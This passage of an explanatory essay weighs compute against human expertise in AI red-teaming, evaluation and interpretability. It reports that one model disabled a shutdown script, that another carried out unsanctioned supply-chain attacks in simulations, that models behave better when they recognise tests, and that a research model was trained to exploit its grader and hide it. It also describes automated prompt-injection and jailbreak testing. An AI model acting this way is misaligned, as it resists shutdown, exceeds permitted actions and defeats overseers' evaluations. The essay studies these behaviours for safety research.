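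Success rates like these can overstate the advantage of automation. If GPT-Red made thousands of attempts per scenario and each person made a few dozen, part of its lead came from the extra attempts. If the participants in the earlier comparison chose their own methods, the most skilled may have been the ones who automated. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when success rates can measure safety at all, and still considers manual work critical for finding new kinds of attack. But the gap between 84% and 13% is large enough that a lab with a well-defined scenario would have little reason to begin by hiring more people to attack it by hand.

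Running AI agents can also be cheaper than hiring testers, though the clearest figures come from ordinary computer security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that two versions of an agent system called ARTEMIS cost about $18 and $59 an hour to run. A professional who tests networks by breaking into them earns about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour. The cheaper version found a similar number of flaws to the more expensive one. It can also run at night, and a company can start twenty copies without recruiting anyone.

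The gain from more attempts follows a simple formula. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and n attempts are independent of one another, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same idea, counting a model as safe only if it withstands all n attempts an attacker is allowed. In one set of automated prompt-injection tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, so p is about 0.21%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. These figures are probably too high, because real attempts resemble each other and tend to fail together.

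Doubling the compute doubles n, the number of attempts. A tester who thinks of a better attack raises p, the chance that each attempt works. When p is small, doubling it helps about as much as doubling n, so testers and compute can substitute for each other. But if none of the attacks the machine can devise works, p is zero and more attempts add nothing, even if a person could find a working attack within a day.

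A lab can also use automated attacks to train its next model to resist them. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, and the share of indirect prompt injections that succeeded in its own automated tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold drop. Gray Swan tested the same model, Astra, with 1,810 attacks selected from two of its 2026 contests. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down about threefold from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Converting both figures to single attempts with the formula gives a drop of about 3.5-fold, still far smaller than the drop in OpenAI's tests.

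Part of the difference may come from how Gray Swan selected its attacks. But a model trained against one attacker should also do best against that attacker, so a lab that tests only with its own tools will overestimate its progress. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Attacks that outsiders invent are a stronger check, because the lab had no part in designing them.

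### Choosing the threat and judging the damage

Someone has to tell an automated red-teaming system what to attempt before it can make attempts at scale. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions given to people and agents. Human testers can use their own judgement to turn a description of the context into attacks. Agents can work with any interface and target, but need a detailed specification of the methods to use. Gray Swan's later contest took a lot of preparation even though people did the attacking. Its organisers wrote 41 situations, each with an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an attacker could plausibly plant text, a harmful action and rules for what counts as success.

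Whether testers find a flaw can depend on the situations they choose. OpenAI's tests before Astra's release in September 2026 found that it respected security limits far more reliably than its predecessor. In one test, the model never attacked planted targets outside its assigned task. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings can both be correct because the tests put the model in different situations, so running OpenAI's test a thousand more times would not have produced the Institute's result.

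Labs promise little of this open-ended searching. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies may do work that their policies leave out. But a company that has a large budget for testing known risks and nobody assigned to look for others would gain more from a few additional people than from doubling its compute.

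Assessing severity also takes judgement. AI judges handle most of the volume, and a contest with 1.8 million attempts could not run without them. In the 2025 contest, an AI system judged each submission first, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute were available to decide appeals. In Anthropic's demonstration, rerunning the automated grader with improvements would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions. But the number of universal jailbreaks reported depended on the company's judgement. Four entrants passed every question, and Anthropic called one result universal and another borderline, and ruled that the other two did not qualify.

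People also decide what score counts as a success. Dziemian and colleagues had a model score each agent's final answer from 0 to 10 and required more than 7 on every criterion. They based that threshold on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A different threshold would have changed the number of successes even if the agents had behaved identically.

Companies don't yet share a scale for severity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it was working with industry partners to define a common rating system for jailbreaks. Without one, a lab can use cheap compute to find many flaws and still need people to work out which to fix first.

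### Can models supply the expertise?

Models now have much of the knowledge that labs used to hire specialists for. On open-ended biology questions, the best models the UK AI Security Institute had tested by October 2025 scored up to 60% higher than people with PhDs, and almost 90% higher on questions about fixing failed experiments. In security, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hard challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. If models are better than specialists at both subjects, a red team could reasonably ask why it should keep paying for specialists.

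In security testing, compute can replace much of the skilled work of finding software flaws. A computer can usually check whether an attack got into the system, so an agent can learn from failed attempts without an expert watching. People still choose which systems to attack and decide what a successful break-in would mean for those who depend on them.

Biology has no such instant check. The specialists in the Institute's biology test scored 38%, so a model that scores 60% higher than they did still gets only about 61%. Newer models may do better, but a high mark on a written answer doesn't prove that the procedure would work. The Institute arranged laboratory tests of selected AI-written protocols to check its scoring. In its account of the public demonstration, Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker could test an answer only by following the instructions, which takes far more time and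 skill than using a grader. A red team faces the same difficulty in judging whether a model's answer is dangerous. It can have models draft the questions and do the first round of marking, but it needs biologists to validate the marking scheme and examine the worst cases.

Using models as experts also depends on access. Anthropic's grader, itself a version of Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. A lab can fix that by using an internal model without refusals, but outsiders need the lab's permission to use one. OpenAI likewise planned to limit Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers at first. An independent red team that can afford to replace its specialists with compute may still have to hire them because the lab hasn't given it access to a model that will do the work.

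## Which parts of an evaluation can compute buy?

An evaluation has seven stages: choosing a risk, writing tasks, collecting results from people for comparison, running the model, scoring its work, interpreting the scores and deciding what to do. Running the model depends mostly on compute, as does a growing share of the scoring. The other stages depend mainly on people, and several become harder as models improve.

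METR's time-horizon evaluation is a useful example because METR has publicly described most of these stages. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself usually works several times faster.

### Choosing a risk and writing tasks

METR studies whether models could do dangerous things without human help, such as copying themselves beyond human control, so it mostly tests software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Choosing these subjects takes expert judgement and almost no compute. For some subjects, designing the test takes a wider group of people. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Clinicians, AI developers and suicide-prevention experts designed it and took public comments for 60 days.

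Writing the tasks is slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. Each task needs instructions that a newcomer can follow and a result that a computer can check.

Even copying a published test takes weeks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a public collection of more than 70 tests for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Volunteers add tests in five-week programmes, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. The volunteers check that leading models score within 5% of the original results. Someone has to investigate larger gaps, which are fairly common because the original authors often leave out their exact settings.

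Models can write much of an evaluation's code, but they still design poor tests. In November 2026, METR had models propose new evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Compute helps more once people have settled the design. Belli and colleagues expanded their set of simulated users from 10 to 100. Clinicians fixed the mix of suicide risk levels, and software assigned the other traits at random. Two models wrote biographical details and sample phrases, and clinicians checked the result. People's time still limited the work, but each hour a clinician spent produced more test material.

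### Timing people

Measuring a time horizon requires knowing how long the tasks take people, and METR calls these human times baselines. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. The attempts covered 148 of 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the times for the other 21. METR used only successful attempts to calculate a task's length, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

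At $60 an hour, roughly what a professional security tester earns, 2,529 hours would cost about $150,000. METR can spread that cost over later models by reusing the times, but the times stop being useful once models can do all the tasks. Three attempts at each of 50 new tasks that take a person 40 hours would need 6,000 hours, more than twice the original total.

The choice of people also affects the result. When METR timed people fixing problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so the same repair could count as an hour's work or a day's depending on who was timed. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by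 less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's baselines are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do.

How long a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

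### Trials with novices

Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. An uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who don't, usually on work that could contribute to serious harm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks resembled part of the process of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but chance could explain that too.

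The completion rates amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI doubled the completion rate from 7% to 14%, a trial would need about 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. More compute would not shorten such a trial, because the participants have to do the laboratory work and the cells have to grow. By the time the results appear, labs may have released several stronger models.

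### Running the model

Compute helps most with running the model, but the evaluator needs access first. For an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and learn how an unfamiliar interface behaves. For an open-weight model, it needs a hosting company that won't keep METR's private tasks.

METR then runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In theory, the runs take a day, so infinitely fast chips would save METR about a day. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious results.

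The cost of the runs depends on how many tokens, or fragments of words, the model reads and writes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) studied the cost of running three well-known tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The cost of testing the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models were often larger and used far more tokens to reason. Across all the models studied, the cost of running a test stayed level or rose. The evidence is weakest for the software test, where the estimated price drop is based on 13 data points and could be zero.

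Evaluators who want to know what the newest model can do before its release can't wait for prices to fall, but they can sometimes save money by testing a sample. A small sample can miss rare cases that matter. In April 2025, the maintainers of the Inspect collection priced the hardest level of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. One run cost $1,265 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. When a full test costs too much, Abbas and colleagues have volunteers run a random part of it, for at most $100 or on 10–20% of the questions. A $100 budget would have paid for about 8% of the GPT-4.5 run or ten complete runs on DeepSeek-R1.

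By 2026, evaluators were running agents for much longer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute on work with Irregular, says that runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 steps averaged under $1 on easy tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, while a few approached $100. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

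That is a trivial amount for a frontier lab, but academic groups can run out of compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four agent systems with a target of 100 million tokens per session, but had enough compute for only fourteen problems. With five sessions per system on each problem, the total came to 28 billion tokens, which would cost about $5,600 at AISI's average price.

Longer tasks will raise these costs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At 20 cents per million tokens, six runs of a billion tokens each would cost $1,200, half the $2,400 a specialist would earn in a 40-hour week at $60 an hour. If the task needed three billion tokens, the six runs would cost $3,600, more than the specialist's pay.

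### What a larger token budget changes

A low score may mean the agent ran out of tokens before finishing. In AISI's cyber tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also measured the task length at which models have an 80% chance of success. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours to 14.

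Models also seemed to be improving faster when they were tested with a larger token budget. Among models released over the previous year, horizons rose about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. An evaluator who keeps the budget fixed to save money may therefore underestimate both the latest model's abilities and the speed of progress.

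Each further gain costs more than the last. AISI found that success rose by about the same amount every time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens per run, raising the cost of a run from $10 to about $130.

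More tokens don't help equally on every test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators normally use on five tests:

| Test | Usual token budget | Largest budget tried | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
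| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where scores barely moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out a cyberattack. A model giving medical advice in a conversation has no similar way to check its advice.

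Evaluators can supply some of that feedback themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer added 9.3 points without feedback on whether they were right, and 25.2 points with it. Someone has to decide which figure better represents the risk. Feedback is realistic for a cyberattack, but providing it would overstate what a model can do for someone who can't check its answers.

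### Scoring

Computers score most of METR's tasks, but a model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task. METR looks for these cases with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores.

Human scoring becomes the largest expense when quality is a matter of professional judgement. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, tested whether chatbots in mental-health conversations help users think for themselves or encourage them to depend on the chatbot. They sent about 125,000 requests to models. Human evaluation took 218 hours and cost $10,528, more than any other part of the study:

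- Expert calibration and writing the scoring manual took 40 hours.
- Training the reviewers and checking their consistency took 15 hours.
- The main round of scoring took 163 hours and cost $6,528.

The researchers could generate ten times as many responses as they could afford to have people score. The models produced 42,230 responses, and people scored about 4,100 of them in the main round. Scoring all 42,230 at the same rate would have taken about 1,700 hours and cost $67,000.

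A model can take over some of this work after experts have shown it how. In VERA-MH, an AI judge answers up to 35 narrow questions about each conversation, most of them yes or no. The judge agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other, scoring at least 0.77 on a scale that corrects for chance. With more compute, the judge could score many more conversations without more clinicians. But the result depends on the clinicians' scoring guide and applies to one narrow risk. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so a judge that works well for one subject needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

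### More runs or more tasks?

Repeating a test reduces the error that comes from a model's varying answers. It does nothing about the error that comes from having only a limited set of tasks. For *n* tasks with *K* runs each, the standard error, a measure of how far a score is likely to be from the true average, is:

standard error = √[(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n]

Scores vary between tasks because some tasks are easier for the model than others, and within a task because the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Abbas and colleagues recommend adding runs only until the variance within tasks is small compared with the variance between tasks.

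METR's results for GPT-5 show how soon that can happen. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks were like coin tosses, the variance would be about 0.167 between tasks and 0.083 within them. The formula then gives these standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error in points |
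|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 4.2 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.1 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 2.0 |

With 100 tasks, even unlimited compute cuts the error by less than a fifth. 600 different tasks cut it by more than half, with no more runs than in the second row. A team with plenty of compute and few tasks should therefore hire people to write more tasks.

### Tests that models recognise

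More tasks make a score more precise, but they don't guarantee that the test is valid, meaning that its results reflect what evaluators want to know. For safety, that is often how a model behaves in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

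Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but in only 0.1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks and treats the rest as real, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.48%. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.22 points. With 100,000 runs, it falls to about 0.02 points, so the evaluators will be very confident in a rate that is about a quarter of the rate in real tasks.

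Compute can still help by producing more varied and realistic test situations. But people have to judge whether those situations resemble real use, and for that they need the lab's records of how customers and staff use the model. Access to those records may then limit the evaluation more than staff or compute does.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

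chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people eight hours, and β is 1. A model with a 24-hour horizon would solve 75% of them, and one with a 48-hour horizon would solve 86%. If the test has six such tasks, the models would solve 4.5 and 5.1 of them on average. The test can't reliably distinguish the two models, even though one has twice the horizon of the other.

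The UK AI Security Institute's estimates of longer cyber horizons relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few human completion times for those tasks. METR had a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called even its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

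Other tests have saturated in the same way. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what that model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved so much of the test that the estimate could only be narrowed to between 8 minutes and an hour.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the updated results. The new tasks have much longer estimated human completion times than the original set. Estimating these times avoids months of timed human work but adds uncertainty.

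Timing people would become harder to sustain as tasks get longer. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original horizons. At that rate, making the longest tasks four times as long would keep a test useful for about eight more months. If METR kept the number of tasks and human attempts the same, the hours of baselining would have to grow eightfold each year, and cheaper chips would not reduce them.

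### Deciding on uncertain evidence

The last stage is to decide whether a result warrants stronger safeguards, a delay or neither. Many frontier labs have committed to basing such decisions on whether models reach certain levels of ability. Those thresholds need to specify a token budget, because AISI's example model could be below a threshold at 2 million tokens and above it at 50 million.

Irregular's cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, helps evaluators choose that budget. It is high at very small budgets because few attempts succeed, then falls as the budget grows, and rises again when agents waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is what a success would cost an efficient attacker. A determined attacker might pay much more, so people still have to decide whose resources the test should represent.

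When tests no longer give a clear answer, labs have to rely more on judgement. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report found that the company's judgement of how far its models could do AI research themselves rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of staff could disagree, at the 95% confidence level. Asking 160 people would lower that limit to about 2%. But employees of one company use the same models and hear much of the same internal evidence, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. A controlled experiment that measured how much research people and models completed would be better evidence than a larger survey, and it would need staff time as well as compute.

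## Is interpretability limited by compute, by researchers or by access to weights?

Access to weights is the first limit, because most interpretability research is impossible without them. For teams that have the weights, the limit depends on the method. Cataloguing the concepts inside a model takes a lot of compute, while tracing how a model reached a single answer takes hours of a researcher's time. Models now do some of the work of interpreting results, but people still have to check which of their explanations are true.

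A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Interpretability researchers search the activations for information that the model's answer leaves out, such as whether the model represents the prompt as a test. One of their simplest tools is the linear probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise one property in the activations. Another is the steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes.

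Neither tool works through an ordinary programming interface, which returns only text, but text is sometimes enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Methods that use activations took a lot of resources on so large a model, so the team first read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. But *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of what happens inside it, which is the main reason to look at the activations as well.

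### Sparse autoencoders

A single activation rarely corresponds to one concept. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions, meaning particular combinations of activations, and nobody knows in advance which directions matter. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 2 models, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

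f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the list of n activations for one token, and f(x) is a list of M features, with M much larger than n. The function σ sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so only a few stay active. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise:

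loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the approximation error, and the second is the number of active features, weighted by λ. A low loss means that the SAE describes activations accurately with few features, but it doesn't measure whether a person can interpret those features.

Each of the two matrices contains n × M numbers, so the arithmetic for training one SAE grows roughly in proportion to n × M × the number of training tokens. Covering a whole model requires an SAE for every layer. With twice as many layers, twice as many activations per layer and twice as many features per SAE, a full set would take eight times the arithmetic on the same text. Running the larger model to collect the activations would also take more compute.

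For Gemma 2's smallest model, which has 2.6 billion parameters and 2,304 activations per token in each layer, the costs rise like this:

| Features in the SAE | Training tokens | SAE parameters | Arithmetic relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 75 million | 1 |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 604 million | 16 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 4.8 billion | 256 |

The largest SAE has nearly twice as many parameters as the entire model, although it describes only one layer.

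Storage also becomes a problem. Suppose researchers record 10 billion tokens from one layer with 4,096 activations per token, at two bytes per number:

10,000,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 82 terabytes

Storing activations from three places in each of 40 layers would take about 9.8 petabytes. Researchers could instead regenerate the activations each time they needed them, but Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing them for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

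Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with over 30 million features in total. The project stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations and used more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also put this at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. One SAE takes fairly little compute to train. At the speed the paper reports, one with 131,072 features takes about a day on eight of Google's older chips. Most of the compute went to covering every layer and training several versions of each SAE, which brought the total to more than 2,000 SAEs.

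*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes dictionaries that span several layers, because a model can spread one concept across them. In the simplest implementation, the computation these dictionaries require grows with the square of the number of layers, so covering 26 layers instead of four would take about 42 times as much. Code that skips inactive features reduces this to about 6.5 times, but the number of parameters still grows with the square. The release's multi-layer dictionaries span all layers for the two smallest models and four layers for the others.

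Ten people wrote the first Gemma Scope paper and six wrote the second, so a small team can use a very large amount of compute. Others can then download the results without repeating the computation. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares new SAEs with those from Gemma Scope, using at most 500 million training tokens. At two bytes per number, the activations for that many tokens take up 2.3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

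### Did they repay their cost?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, then tried them on new datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE features to do best on the new prompts, because it had less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, and the SAE classifiers did worse. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

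A linear probe needs labelled examples but very little compute, so a compute-intensive method that can't match it is hard to justify. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods performed as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several tasks. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong alternative to compare them with.

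More compute may not help sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find better features, because the training loss can improve without the features getting better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the harmful-request test was a poor way to evaluate SAEs. It measured whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, and he thinks even a perfect SAE might have lost. He expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect the right labelled examples. For instance, it may be hard to get examples that show whether a model tells people what it believes or what it thinks they believe, because its answers look the same when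 the two agree. Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones.

Google DeepMind's team largely accepts that distinction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says SAEs helped uncover a hidden goal and signs of planning, but judges them not useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. The team now prefers to choose a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first and look for signs of progress within about two weeks.

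Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this approach with a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector. Researchers can calculate such a vector by comparing activations on a prompt that describes a test with those on a matching prompt that doesn't, which requires access to the weights but almost no compute.

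Others still want a complete account of how models work. Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post added that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries. The DeepMind team concedes that it may miss some breakthroughs, but thinks too many researchers already prefer open-ended work. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps are partly right and both miss something.

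The team's account of 2024 is the best evidence on which input was scarce. The team spent much of that year improving SAEs' accuracy and sparsity, and later concluded that these measures had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. Doubling its chips would have produced more SAEs with smaller errors, but having a few researchers test SAEs on practical tasks would probably have helped more.

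### Circuit tracing

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in a model. Circuit tracing tries to show how some features lead to others and finally to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes the method:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates part of the model's computation using sparse features.
2. They substitute it for that part, which gives them a "replacement model" that is easier to read.
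3. For a chosen prompt, software draws an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the output.
4. A researcher works out what the features mean and tests the explanation, for example by changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

The first three steps depend mostly on compute and the last mostly on people. When Anthropic introduced the method, the last step took a few hours even for prompts of tens of words, and the graphs captured a fraction of the model's computation. If a 30-word prompt took three hours and the time grew in proportion to length, 10,000 words of reasoning would take 1,000 hours, or more than half a working year, and faster chips would save almost none of that time.

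Later tools have reduced the work of producing a graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates graphs for popular open-weight models and a website for exploring the graphs. Gemma Scope 2 supplies trained cross-layer transcoders for its two smallest models. McDougall and colleagues found that these need fewer features than transcoders trained one layer at a time to account for the same share of the influence on an answer. Smaller graphs should be quicker to read, but a person still has to decide what they mean.

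### Models that explain models

Models now do most of the labelling of features. A person who spent one minute on each of the first Gemma Scope's 30 million features would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. For Gemma Scope 2, a model compared passages where a feature was active with others where it wasn't, then wrote an explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict which passages in a mixed list would activate the feature. This test measures only how well a label predicts when a feature is active, so a feature can have an excellent label and still be useless.

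Other systems do not use features. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained copies of a model to answer ordinary questions about its activations. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of finding what a model hides. Researchers still have to check the answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies blind spots for particular concepts, where an oracle may fail to report something the activations represent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed, then reversing the two options in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last.

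An oracle also needs someone to think of the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works without one. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For Gemma 3 27B, the main part of this training took a day and a half on 16 chips, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per chip-hour.

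Using a natural language autoencoder (NLA) also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains. Explaining a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain much longer transcripts in full, so someone has to choose which parts to examine.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether NLAs could help an AI agent investigate a model without human involvement. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. The agent had to discover this motive from odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders showed features for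 individual habits, but not the motive behind them.

With more compute, a lab could run the agent again. If each run had a 13.5% chance of success and the runs were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 runs found the motive. But around 14 of the 16 reports would be wrong. The grader in Anthropic's test knew the right answer, but in a real investigation people would have to work out which report to believe.

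Access to the training data made the task much easier. Agents that could search the text from the model's first stage of training often found the planted documents almost immediately, and NLAs then added nothing. Anthropic points out that real misalignment may not come from any identifiable set of documents, so such a search won't always work.

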